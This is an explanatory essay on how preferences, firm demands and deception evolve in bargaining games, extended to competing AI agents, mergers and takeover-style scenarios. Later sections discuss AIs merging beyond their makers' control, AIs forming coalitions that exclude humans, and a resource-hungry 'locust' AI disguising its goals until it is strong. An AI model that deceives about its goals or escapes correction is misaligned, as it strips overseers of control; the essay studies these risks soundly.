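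This is evidence for a fixed demand, but not for a large one. The agent that does best in Ellingsen's model accepts any share of at least half and rejects anything smaller, so two such agents always reach a deal. An agent that demanded eighty percent would get nothing from most of that population.

Uncertainty about the size of the pie makes firmness less useful. Suppose the pie is worth $100 or $60 with equal probability, and obstinate agents fix their demands before they find out which. Two agents that insist on $50 reach a deal only half the time, so each averages $25. An adaptable agent facing one of them gets $50 or $10 and averages $30. Adaptable agents can therefore spread, and they make greed profitable again. Ellingsen found that with enough uncertainty, adaptable agents coexist with greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations fail.

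Even with a pie of known size, the even split may be less secure than the mathematical results imply. Dawid and Dermietzel simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds of bargaining. The agents imitated successful ones and occasionally switched to a random strategy. When they could only make fixed demands, they quickly settled on half and stayed there. When the researchers added the adaptable strategy, the even split still lasted for long periods but occasionally collapsed.

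By about round 20,000 of one typical run, many agents had drifted from insisting on half to being adaptable. This made no visible difference, because both kinds still split the pie evenly. Then a few agents began to demand all of it. They did so well against adaptable agents that they spread through the population, and soon almost every meeting ended without a deal. The even split took nearly 10,000 rounds to return.

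Collapses did less damage when agents could see more of each other's results. In one set of runs, each agent could copy only the best of five randomly chosen agents, and the average payoff was about $30 for every $100 at stake. When agents could copy the best of all 100, the average was $46, close to the maximum of $50. These agents still lost the even split at times, but they returned to it much faster.

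Obstinate agents may also survive because they are simple. Abreu and Gul's model of bluffing assumes that some agents never give in. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, tried to explain where such agents come from. They assumed that rational agents pay a cost for their more sophisticated behaviour, and showed that a stable population must then contain obstinate agents, however small the cost. One reason is that if everyone were flexible and split evenly, an agent that demanded half without thinking would get the same $50 and avoid the cost.

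In a stable population, every surviving kind of agent has the same net payoff, because otherwise the kind with the highest payoff would still be spreading. Survival therefore doesn't mean that an agent does better than the other survivors. In their 2001 working paper, Abreu and Sethi add that stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire pie. Obstinate agents are most common when almost none of the pie is lost and when almost all of it is.

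### The secret handshake

When agents can increase the total payoff as well as divide it, evolution can favour cooperation. For example, in one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0. Agents that want only their own payoff all defect, so each earns 2.

Now suppose a few agents with new preferences appear. These mutants would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it, and they can recognise one another. When a mutant meets one of the original agents, or incumbents, both defect and earn 2. When two mutants meet, they cooperate and each earns 4. If mutants are 1 per cent of the population, they average 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 2.02, while incumbents average 2. The mutants' advantage grows as they spread. When they make up half the population, they average 3, while incumbents still average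 2.

The economist Arthur Robson described this effect in 1990, and it became known as the secret handshake. It threatens any custom that wastes part of the available gains. In a population of "eighty percent" agents, everyone gets nothing. If 1 per cent of the population were mutants that demand $80 from outsiders but split evenly among themselves, those mutants would earn 50 cents on average, which is enough for them to spread.

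The two firms that enjoyed selling too much could also lose out to mutants that recognize each other by a secret handshake. The mutants could sell 4.8 units against the incumbents, as the incumbents do, but only 3 against each other. When two mutants met, each would then make $18 instead of $11.52. The earlier calculation ruled this out because it allowed only one taste to evolve, so no firm could treat its own kind differently. Whether evolution leads to mutual harm or to cooperation can therefore depend on how many kinds of preferences are possible.

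The handshake needs a signal that incumbents don't already use, and a population that doesn't punish unfamiliar signals. When preferences themselves are the signal, a new one is easy to find. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, construct mutants that differ from incumbents in how they rank some outcome that never occurs. The difference doesn't affect what they do, but it lets them recognise each other.

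Mutants have a harder time invading when incumbents punish them. Suppose incumbents cooperate with each other only half the time, at random, and so earn 3 each on average. If they defect against anyone whose preferences look unfamiliar, mutants get at most 2 from them. Even if mutants earn 4 with each other, they average at most 2.02 when they are 1 per cent of the population. This is well below 3, so the handshake fails. In 2009 Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics studied preferences that can depend on the opponent's preferences in this way. They found that almost any outcome could be stable if it gave each agent more than it could guarantee itself alone. A wasteful custom can therefore last indefinitely if the population is hostile enough to newcomers.

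### When preferences are hidden or faked

In a 2007 paper, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how much the handshake depends on recognition. They allowed any preference that concerned only the two agents' actions to arise, and varied the probability that agents could see each other's preferences. When agents always or almost always could, only efficient outcomes survived. In this branch of economics, "efficient" usually means giving the largest total payoff, which is narrower than the earlier meaning. When agents could never see each other's preferences, self-interested behaviour survived.

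In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators that can't recognise each other have to treat everyone alike. A few agents that always cooperate earn almost nothing among defectors, because nearly everyone they meet defects. In a population of cooperators, a hidden defector earns 6 in almost every meeting.

A partial view of others' preferences may leave no stable outcome. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, give a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable if there is any chance that agents see each other's preferences. In Heller and Mohlin's version, mutual cooperation is unstable if there is any chance that they don't. These results have less bearing on real populations than they seem to, because a population counts as stable only if it can withstand every kind of mutant and every way agents might respond to it. Heller and Mohlin suggest that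 a weaker test, or a study of how behaviour changes over time, would be more informative in such cases.

Not every game has this problem. If the outcome with the largest total payoff is also one that no selfish agent would want to depart from, it can be stable whether preferences are visible, hidden or somewhere in between. For example, when two drivers keep to the same side of the road, neither gains by switching alone.

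Agents may also fake their preferences. Many of these models treat the visibility of preferences as fixed, but the expressions and habits that reveal a person's feelings evolved, and so did the ability to imitate them. If cooperators earn more, mimics that look like cooperators and then defect will earn even more.

Heller and Mohlin let deception evolve along with preferences. Each agent has a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce its fitness more. A more sophisticated agent has some chance of deceiving a less sophisticated one. If it succeeds, it sees the other's preferences and chooses what the other believes it will do. If it fails, both agents see each other's preferences.

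Heller and Mohlin show that in most games, including the usual prisoner's dilemma, a population can be stable only if everyone plays the efficient outcome. When agents have some way to punish a defector, that outcome is stable if and only if:

g ≤ c, where c is the smallest value of k/q

Here g is the most an agent can gain by departing from the efficient outcome when the other sticks to it, k is the cost of a given level of sophistication, and q is the chance that an agent at that level deceives an agent with no sophistication. Heller and Mohlin call c the effective cost of deception.

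In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 6 instead of 4, so g is 2. Suppose a modest amount of sophistication lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and lets it deceive cooperators 20 per cent of the time. Then k/q is 2.5, which is greater than g. Deceivers get at most 4 + 0.2 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.9, which is less than the 4 that honest cooperators get, so they die out.

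But suppose there is also a more elaborate deception that takes 1 off the agent's payoff (k = 1) and works 80 per cent of the time (q = 0.8), so its k/q is 1.25. An agent using it earns 4 + 0.8 × 2 − 1 = 4.6, so the deception spreads, and cooperation is no longer stable. Its k is twice that of the simpler deception, but its k/q is lower. Whether cooperation is stable therefore depends on the available deception with the lowest k/q.

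Once deception becomes easy enough, this game has no stable population. Heller and Mohlin suspect that the population would instead cycle endlessly. At times, almost everyone would be naive and cooperative. Deceivers would then thrive, and the population would become a mix of more and less sophisticated agents who often failed to cooperate.

For this kind of cooperation to be stable, cooperators must also stop cooperating with anyone they can see is unreliable. Heller and Mohlin's list of suitable punishments includes demanding the entire surplus in a bargaining game. An agent that kept cooperating with defectors would give them a payoff of 6 every time, so a population of such agents couldn't last even if everyone's preferences were visible.

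### Choosing whom to deal with

Most of these models match agents at random. If agents tend to meet their own kind instead, cooperation can spread even when nobody can see anyone's preferences. Suppose an agent meets another of its kind with probability r and otherwise meets someone at random. In a population of defectors, a rare mutant that always cooperates earns about 4r, while defectors earn 2, so the mutant spreads if r is above one half. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), unselfish preferences survive in these models mainly because similar agents meet each other and because such preferences can serve as a commitment.

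Agents may also choose their own partners. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), any two agents can leave their current partners and pair up if both prefer to. They then play a combination of actions from which neither wants to deviate, and they can toss a coin to decide who takes which role.

Wang and Wu show that neither pure selfishness nor pure concern for the total payoff is sure to succeed. In games like the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Agents that care only about the total can be exploited, because they don't mind who gets it. Suppose two partners earn 10 between them if one leads and the other assists, with 8 going to the leader and 2 to the assistant. If they don't divide the roles, each gets 4. An agent that cares only about the total will assist a selfish leader forever, since the total would be no higher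 than 10 with any other partner.

One kind of agent that can prevail cares first about the total payoff and second about its own. It insists on a total of 10, then wants the largest share it can get. If it gets only 2, it can leave, find another agent like itself and toss a coin for the leading role, so that each gets 5 on average. These agents end up with the largest total and, on average, divide it equally, although none of them values equality.

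The agent has to rank its two aims strictly. If it instead trades them off by adding some fraction of its partner's payoff to its own, it will lose out to another type in at least one game. A fixed weight on its partner's payoff will sometimes lead it to sacrifice the total for its own benefit, or to accept too little for the sake of the total.

Wang and Wu call the other successful kind of agent parochial. Parochial agents get no satisfaction from dealing with outsiders, and with their own kind they care only about the joint payoff. Outsiders can't exploit them for long, because they want nothing from outsiders and leave to pair up with each other.

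When preferences are private, parochial agents have an important advantage in leaving bad partners. An agent that cares first about the total payoff and second about its own may hesitate to leave, because the next partner might be an exploiter. A parochial agent has nothing to lose by leaving an outsider, since it places no value on that partnership. Wang and Wu show that agents then sort themselves by whatever visible labels they carry, and that parochial agents earn at least as much on average as any competing type.

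The model lets agents leave and find a new partner easily and without penalty, which favours agents that depend on sorting. When partners are scarce or switching is slow, an agent may have to put up with exploitation for some time. In a long negotiation, it may have no other partner to turn to.

### Enlarging the total and dividing it

The evidence for firm demands and the evidence for cooperation come mostly from different kinds of games. A secret handshake works by letting mutants produce more together than incumbents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two mutants who meet each get 4 instead of 2. But if incumbents already divide $100 without waste, two mutants can't both do better, because whatever one gains the other loses. Selection can therefore remove failed negotiations without favouring any particular division.

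The division depends on whether agents can trade places. In Ellingsen's model, all agents belong to one population and face the same range of opponents, which leads to an even split. Wang and Wu's agents can insist on an equal share because another agent of the same kind would offer one.

Tu and Juang study populations with permanently different roles, such as buyers and sellers. When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, stable outcomes have to be efficient in the broader sense that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Many outcomes meet this condition. Tu and Juang show that, with two populations, any of these outcomes can be stable, whether or not preferences are visible, provided that each side would lose by changing its own action alone.

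Suppose sellers and buyers each name a share of $100 and get nothing if the shares add up to more. If sellers always ask for $80 and buyers for $20, a seller that asked for more would lose the deal, and one that asked for less would get less. The same is true of buyers, so this split can last, as could an even split or one that gave buyers $80. Buyers that asked for $50 would do worse than other buyers while sellers kept asking for $80, even though all buyers would be better off with an even split. A firm demand can therefore persist as long as the other side is used to meeting it, and changing it would not make the outcome more efficient, because each of these splits already uses the full $100.

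Competition over a fixed total can also waste resources that these definitions of efficiency don't count. Heller and Mohlin illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors, where the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Suppose an agent can give up 1 to become sophisticated enough to beat every naive opponent, and any further sophistication would reduce its payoff by more than 2. Agents of equal sophistication win and lose equally often, so if they all give up 1 to become sophisticated, each ends up 1 worse off on average than if they had all stayed naive.

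If 99 per cent of agents each give up 1 unit of payoff to be sophisticated, they gain back 0.01 on average from the few naive agents, for a total of −0.99. Naive agents meet sophisticated ones 99 per cent of the time and lose 1 each time, so they also average −0.99. Neither kind has an advantage, and the population is stable. The total winnings are always zero, so every way of playing counts as efficient, and a secret handshake can't improve the outcome. The whole loss comes from what agents give up to outwit each other, and if none of them did so, everyone would average 0.

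None of these models includes a literal merger. Agents can care about each other's payoffs, but they don't negotiate a combined goal or hand their resources to a successor. The closest equivalent is Wang and Wu's agent that cares only about the total payoff, since it gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. But it does this even when its partner is selfish, so others can exploit it, whereas in a merger each side changes its goal only if the other does too.

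Parochial agents come closer to this because they share a goal only with their own kind, but they start out with that goal and never have to bargain over its weights. A model of mergers would also need a rule for how merged agents spread. Suppose two agents that earned 2 each merge and then earn 8 as one agent. If success depends on how many resources an agent controls, the merged agent has four times what each had before and twice what they had together. If it depends on how many independent agents pursue a goal, the merger has reduced that number from two to one.

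## Many AI agents: coalitions, holdouts and extreme competition

When only two agents bargain, neither can make the deal with someone else. In a larger group, some agents can reach a deal among themselves and leave out anyone who asks for too much.

### Three agents and $100

Suppose three agents can make $100 by working together, any two of them can make $60, and one alone makes nothing. The first agent has rewritten its goal so that it refuses any share below $60. The other two would have $40 to share if they included it and $60 if they merged without it, so they leave it out and it gets nothing.

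The first agent can extract at most $40, because the others can make $60 without it and $100 with it. When only two agents split $100, the one facing a fixed demand gets nothing without a deal, so it is better off accepting even a demand for $99.

In economics, the core is the set of divisions that no group would gain by abandoning, as *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025) explains. Here the core contains every division of the $100 in which nobody gets more than $40. This means everyone gets at least $20, since the other two get at most $80 between them. An even split and a $40–$40–$20 split are both in the core.

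Fixed demands can still clash. If all three agents insist on $40, their demands add up to $120, and any two of them demand $80 when a pair has only $60 to share. Everyone gets nothing, although the others could have met the demand if only one agent had insisted on $40.

Sometimes, however the agents divide their gains, some pair could make more by leaving. *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* (2015) gives an example in which any two of three agents can make three quarters of what all three can make together. If all three can make $100, any two can make $75. An even split of the $100 gives two agents about $67 between them, so they leave and take $37.50 each. The third agent then offers one of them $45 to switch sides and keeps $30. The agent left out can then offer the third agent $35 and keep $40, and the offers can continue this way without end.

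This happens whenever each pair can make more than $66.67. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so when the three agents split $100, the amounts the pairs receive add up to $200. Giving every pair more than $66.67 would take more than $200.

A permanent merger stops the cycle, and agents that join early get more. In the original example, suppose two agents merge and then bargain with the third as a single agent. If bargaining fails, the merged pair gets $60 and the third agent gets nothing, so Nash's solution splits the remaining $40 evenly. The pair gets $80, or $40 for each original member, and the third agent gets $20. Agents therefore have a reason to rush into mergers, as they do with commitments, and rushing leaves them less time to check their partners.

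### When everyone has to agree

A holdout regains its power if the other two agents can make nothing without it. A demand for $60 leaves them $20 each, which is better than nothing, and even a demand for $98 leaves them $1 each. A holdout has the same power when the rules require everyone's consent. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) uses unanimous consent as its ideal for collective decisions, but accepts that holdouts and strategic vetoes are a serious objection to requiring it in practice.

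But a veto also protects agents that a majority would exploit. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had a language model play three representatives, each seeking the best payoff for its own group. One representative chose a final offer, and all three voted on it. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 passed 15 of 24 offers under majority rule, and all 15 made some group worse off than no deal. When all three representatives had to agree, only two of 24 offers passed, and both helped every group.

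A second experiment suggests that deals were so rare because of what the proposers offered, not because the representatives were holding out for more. In 60 games with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, the representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could request another plan before the proposer made an offer. It always requested one that would benefit all three groups. In one game, the groups would have received 41, 42 and 42 without a deal, and the requested plan would have given them 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered a plan that gave them 77, 33 and 71. The second group's representative predictably vetoed it, since its group would get more without a deal.

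When the proposer saw the payoffs and a reminder that the offer needed three yes votes, only six of the 60 games ended in a deal that helped everyone. When Ali also showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Picking plans at random would do about as well, since two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups and vetoed every offer that hurt their own. Each game had one final offer, so the voters couldn't hold out for better terms, and the experiment doesn't show how AI agents would use a veto in longer talks.

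### One reputation, two opponents

Dealing with several agents at once can also make a reputation for toughness less useful. In Abreu and Gul's model of two bargainers, an agent does better if its opponent thinks it is more likely to be obstinate. In *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026), a central agent bargains with two opponents at once. It is either obstinate with both or flexible with both, and everyone sees every concession. Once it gives in to one opponent, the other knows it is flexible. The central agent never does better than it would in two separate negotiations, and it sometimes does worse.

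The trouble starts when one of the opponents is the most likely of the three to be obstinate. That opponent can wait at first, so only the weaker opponent might give in while the central agent holds out. But holding out delays both settlements, so the central agent will keep waiting only if the weaker opponent gives in faster than it would in a separate dispute. With the numbers used earlier, in which each side demands 0.6 of the total and discounts the future at 0.1 a year, the required rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 a year if the two disputes are of equal size.

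If a weaker opponent is expected to give in quickly but doesn't, it soon looks obstinate. This strengthens its position, and the central agent may have to give in to it at the start. If the central agent's reputation lies between those of its opponents, it and the stronger opponent lose, while the weaker one gains. The weaker opponent gains most when the central agent has more at stake in its dispute with the stronger one. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser suggest that small creditors can win disproportionately good terms this way from a government renegotiating its debts with all its creditors.

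Linking the disputes changes nothing if the central agent is at least as likely to be obstinate as either opponent. An AI that bargains in public with many others would therefore need a stronger reputation for obstinacy than any of them to be sure of avoiding this loss.

### Merging until one is left

If larger groups can always make more, mergers may continue until every agent has joined. In the three-agent example, two agents that have merged still gain by bringing in the third, because there is another $40 to share. Dai suggested in 2008 that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single AI that pursued a weighted average of their original goals.

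If AIs merge by rewriting themselves, the last two groups will lack the third party that Dai thought they would need. They might build a new AI together instead. But if they couldn't agree on one, each would again face a single opponent that it couldn't replace, so a fixed demand would regain the leverage it lost when there were others to deal with.

In 2019 Dai returned to the idea and considered what it would mean for people. The economist Robin Hanson had compared living among far more capable robots to retiring in a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they need a country that respects property rights. If robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected humans, humans could live comfortably on what they owned. Dai replied that AIs able to merge their goals wouldn't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans couldn't rely on sharing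 the AIs' legal system.

Dai was also concerned about corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that humans couldn't correct, or that different humans could correct in a different way. Suppose a company can correct its paperclip AI, but nobody can correct a rival thumbtack AI. If the company could also correct the merged AI, it could remove thumbtacks from the merged AI's goal, so the thumbtack AI would refuse to merge. If the company couldn't correct the merged AI, the paperclip AI would have helped build a successor outside the company's control, which a corrigible AI shouldn't do.

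How much this would handicap the paperclip AI depends on what it can do instead. In the earlier example of two resources, merging produced 200 of each product, while trading produced 190 because it used up 10. An AI that could only trade would be 5 per cent behind, which its makers might accept to keep control. If it couldn't trade safely either, it could make only 150 from its own half, and war could leave it with less. Two correctable AIs might also merge if their makers agreed to share control of the merged AI, though the makers would then have to bargain over who could order which corrections.

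Even a loss of 5 per cent matters if agents that fall behind cannot survive. Dai's argument is therefore most worrying when competition is severe.

### What extreme competition does to goals

Miller and colleagues distinguish three environments an AI might be in. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it can ignore how others treat it and keep its goal. If it faces a few agents powerful enough to matter, it will probably change its goal somewhat. If it competes with many equals and can't survive when it does slightly worse than they do, it may give up almost everything it originally wanted.

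They set four conditions for this last environment:

- many AIs compete for limited resources that they need to survive;
- an AI that is slightly less competitive than its neighbours dies;
- every AI has access to the same technology;
- the AIs don't coordinate to reduce the competition.

The third condition rules out an AI whose better machines make up for its inefficiency. Miller and colleagues think this condition could eventually hold if there is a limit to what science can discover and everyone reaches it.

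They then imagine that each AI meets a randomly chosen partner every day and plays a game like the prisoner's dilemma. The AIs can rely on each other to cooperate only if both have goals that visibly commit them to it. Let p be the share of an AI's utility function that concerns influencing other agents, for instance by making it a loyal ally or a dangerous enemy. The rest, 1 − p, goes to whatever else it wants, such as paperclips. An AI with a higher p wins more resources, because others would rather ally with an AI that puts 51 per cent of its utility function's weight on not betraying friends than with one that puts 50 per cent.

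Suppose there are 100 such AIs and enough resources for 70. If all of them set p at 50 per cent, one that moves to 51 is sure to survive. The others have to follow, and the same reasoning applies at each new level, so p approaches 100 per cent unless something stops the process.

One of the three writers uses a grimmer version to introduce students to game theory. A starving city asks Lord Voldemort for help. He destroys its remaining food and promises that the 70 per cent of people who have mutilated themselves the most by tomorrow will never need to eat again. If the survivors' lives were much better than death, some of the others would hurt themselves a little more to take their places. So nearly everyone either accepts death or hurts themselves until living is barely better than dying.

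The race to raise p differs from a merger. When a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker each adopt both goals in equal parts, the thumbtack maker adds the weight on paperclips that the paperclip maker gives up. Miller and colleagues call this conservation of preferences. In the race, all the AIs reduce the weight on their original goals, and no other AI adds it back.

The percentages can exaggerate the loss, however. An AI may put 99 per cent of the weight on keeping its promises and still spend most of its time making paperclips, if it seldom has anything to gain by breaking a promise. Likewise, the penalty in the "eighty percent" agent's goal was far larger than anything it could earn, yet it still wanted dollars. The AI stops making paperclips only if influencing others uses up the resources it would have spent on them. Under the second condition it probably would, because the AI could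 use any spare resources to become more competitive. But then an AI that still cared only about paperclips would also have to spend nearly everything on staying alive.

### Ways out of the race

The fourth condition is the easiest to doubt. All 100 AIs would rather keep p at 50 per cent than let it rise to 99, since about the same number would survive and the survivors would keep more of what they wanted. They could agree to cap p, as the people in the starving city could agree to limit how much they hurt themselves.

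Each AI would then be tempted to cheat. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agreement might hold because a higher p helps an AI only if others can see it, so a cheat has to reveal itself to benefit. But an AI that had promised to keep half its weight on paperclips could secretly lower that weight and reveal the change to just one neighbour, its chosen ally. They conclude that nobody can be confident AIs would escape the race.

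The survivors would not necessarily end up alike, either. Miller and colleagues suggest that if one utility function were best for gaining resources, every AI without it would die. But the best one near a black hole might do poorly in the empty space between galaxies, and which one is best can also depend on what other agents want. Aggressive and passive AIs, for instance, could coexist because each type has an advantage when it is rare, as with the greedy and adaptable agents in Ellingsen's model.

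Convergence may even undermine one of the conditions it depends on. AIs that came to share a goal such as making paperclips would find it easier to cooperate, and if they did cooperate, the fourth condition would no longer hold. But if each came to want only its own survival, they would still be rivals. The AIs' original goals might also survive in part. An AI that had agreed to change its goal only when this was better for paperclips would presumably still give paperclips some weight, and even a small share of a very large AI's resources could make an enormous number of them.

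Dai's prediction and this one can't both come true, because a single merged AI has no competitors. Extreme competition among AIs requires something that prevents them from merging, such as distance, distrust or a rule against it.

### Cooperation among rough equals

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that competition often produces cooperation, because a group that works together usually beats individuals who fight one another. On this view, affection, anger at cheats and the idea of fairness spread among humans because they helped groups stay together, and competing AIs might develop something similar.

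Plankton are some evidence that harsh competition needn't make all competitors the same. Plankton species compete for light in much the same ocean water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. Millidge points out that when one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it. In politics, weaker agents can check a dominant one by forming a coalition. If three agents have strengths of 40, 30 and 30, the two weaker ones have a combined strength of 60 and can stop the first from taking over, but they couldn't if its strength were 70.

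Millidge therefore expects cooperation only when many agents have roughly equal power, gain from working together, remember how others behaved, communicate well, and can catch cheats. Their computing power must also be limited. A rule such as "don't steal" saves an agent from working out each time whether it would get away with theft. Agents with enough computing power could drop the rule and calculate the best moment to betray a partner, although they might find that this moment never comes.

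One serious objection from readers of the transcript is that an agent that cooperates because it is useful will stop when it isn't, unlike an agent that cares about its partner. AIs in a coalition could also trust one another and leave humans out, much as humans cooperate with one another while treating other species badly. A reply defending the talk grants that cooperation between AIs need not involve humans. Humans would be most likely to fail the condition of roughly equal power, because they might have little to offer a coalition or to threaten it with.

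### Minds that merge and come apart

AIs could cooperate so closely that they merge into much larger minds. Millidge compares this to the point in evolution when single cells began to form animals. Human empires stay limited partly because a ruler has to send out generals and officials, who may seize power or keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

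An AI with a goal that nobody else shares could still join such a mind. Millidge says in the talk that an agent that doesn't care about paperclips won't join a mind that does, so a mind that grows by attracting members would need values with broad appeal. One reader disagreed, arguing that an AI that wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power could join in return for a goal that is 99 per cent paperclips and 1 per cent staples, and both sides could gain. This seems right, although the newcomer should bargain for an agreed number of staples instead of a 1 per cent weight in the goal. If every unit of material could make either product equally well, a mind with that goal would make only paperclips.

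The merger might also be temporary. Millidge suggests that AIs could copy slime moulds, whose cells live separately, gather to reproduce and then scatter. The AIs could then combine for a war or a large project without permanently giving up their goals. But a merged AI would judge a plan to split up by its merged goal. In the example of two resources, splitting would reduce its output from 200 of each product to 150 if the parts couldn't trade, so it would refuse unless its builders had made the end date binding. The builders would also have to agree in advance how to divide the assets afterwards, which brings back much of the bargaining that a merger is supposed to avoid.

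Permanent mergers can fail from within. Millidge calls one danger "mind cancer", where a part of the merged mind starts copying itself for its own benefit, as a cancer cell does in a body. A merged AI would have to watch its parts for this, so it would still need some of the supervision that Dai hoped it would avoid.

Distance makes the problem worse. Signals would take minutes to cross a mind built around a star, so a thought involving the whole mind could take as long. A colony at the next star would be years away by radio, so it would have to act mostly on its own, and its goals might drift. According to Millidge, an AI wouldn't send out a colony it expected to develop different aims. How far one mind can spread therefore depends on how well it can keep its successors' goals fixed. If it can't do this reliably, Dai's single AI either stays small or splits into many agents again.

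### Can good values compete?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in a 2025 talk whether agents with good values would lose to agents that cared only about power. He separates two problems that people often confuse. One is an arms race, in which every side would prefer that everyone spent less on weapons, so they all have a reason to seek an agreement. The race to raise p is like this. The other, harder problem arises when some agents have an advantage because of what they want, and wouldn't want an agreement.

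The strategy-stealing assumption, a term from the researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that an agent doesn't need to change its goal to compete, since it can copy whatever its rivals do and pursue its own goal later. For example, a kind AI competing with a paperclip maker could gather resources in the same way and then use them to help people.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, which the talk calls a locust. Suppose it can reach the next galaxy 1 per cent faster by burning up the one it is in. A paperclip maker would hate to waste a galaxy that way, so it would gladly agree with its rivals that none of them should. The locust wants to burn the galaxy, so it gains nothing from a joint slowdown, though it might accept a treaty that let it grow faster than it would in a war.

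Other differences between agents could also affect how well they compete. An agent that refuses to lie or to cause suffering can't copy a strategy that requires it, and one that protects humans has to defend something vulnerable. Agents also differ in how much they care whether their successors share their goals. Suppose a careless AI doubles its copies every year, while a careful one uses some of its effort to check its copies, so their number grows by only 90 per cent a year. After 20 years, the careless AI has about 2.8 times as many copies. Many of them may no longer share its goal, so the careless AI may have served that goal badly, but the careful AI still has to compete with all of them.

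This is a disadvantage of fixed goals that bargaining between two agents doesn't reveal. How serious it is depends on whether a slight lead is enough to destroy a rival. In online discussion of the talk, one reader thought there was an 80 per cent chance that whoever reached resources in space first could defend them with little effort. If so, a careful AI could keep what it had even if others expanded faster, and Miller and colleagues' second condition would not hold.

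Millidge's coalitions offer another defence if they act early. Suppose a locust starts with 1 per cent of all resources and a coalition holds the rest. If the locust's holdings grow 1 per cent a year faster than the coalition's, it needs about 460 years to catch up. If they grow 10 per cent a year faster, it needs about 48. In either case the coalition is much stronger at first, so it could stop the locust if it recognised the danger. But it would have to know what the locust wanted, and a locust that expected this would have good reason to pretend to be a paperclip maker until it had grown.

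Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to keep agents like the locust from becoming powerful. Carlsmith is less certain that a future full of locusts would be worthless. They would still need great intelligence and technology, and they might be conscious if any mind that can reflect on itself is conscious. Still, Carlsmith finds a terrible outcome plausible enough that nobody should simply let such a future happen.

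Preventing it would be dangerous as well. A coalition that could inspect every agent's goals and suppress the agents it feared could also suppress harmless newcomers or make its own mistakes permanent. It would have to apply the same controls to its members, since any of them might change its goal or build a successor with a different one.
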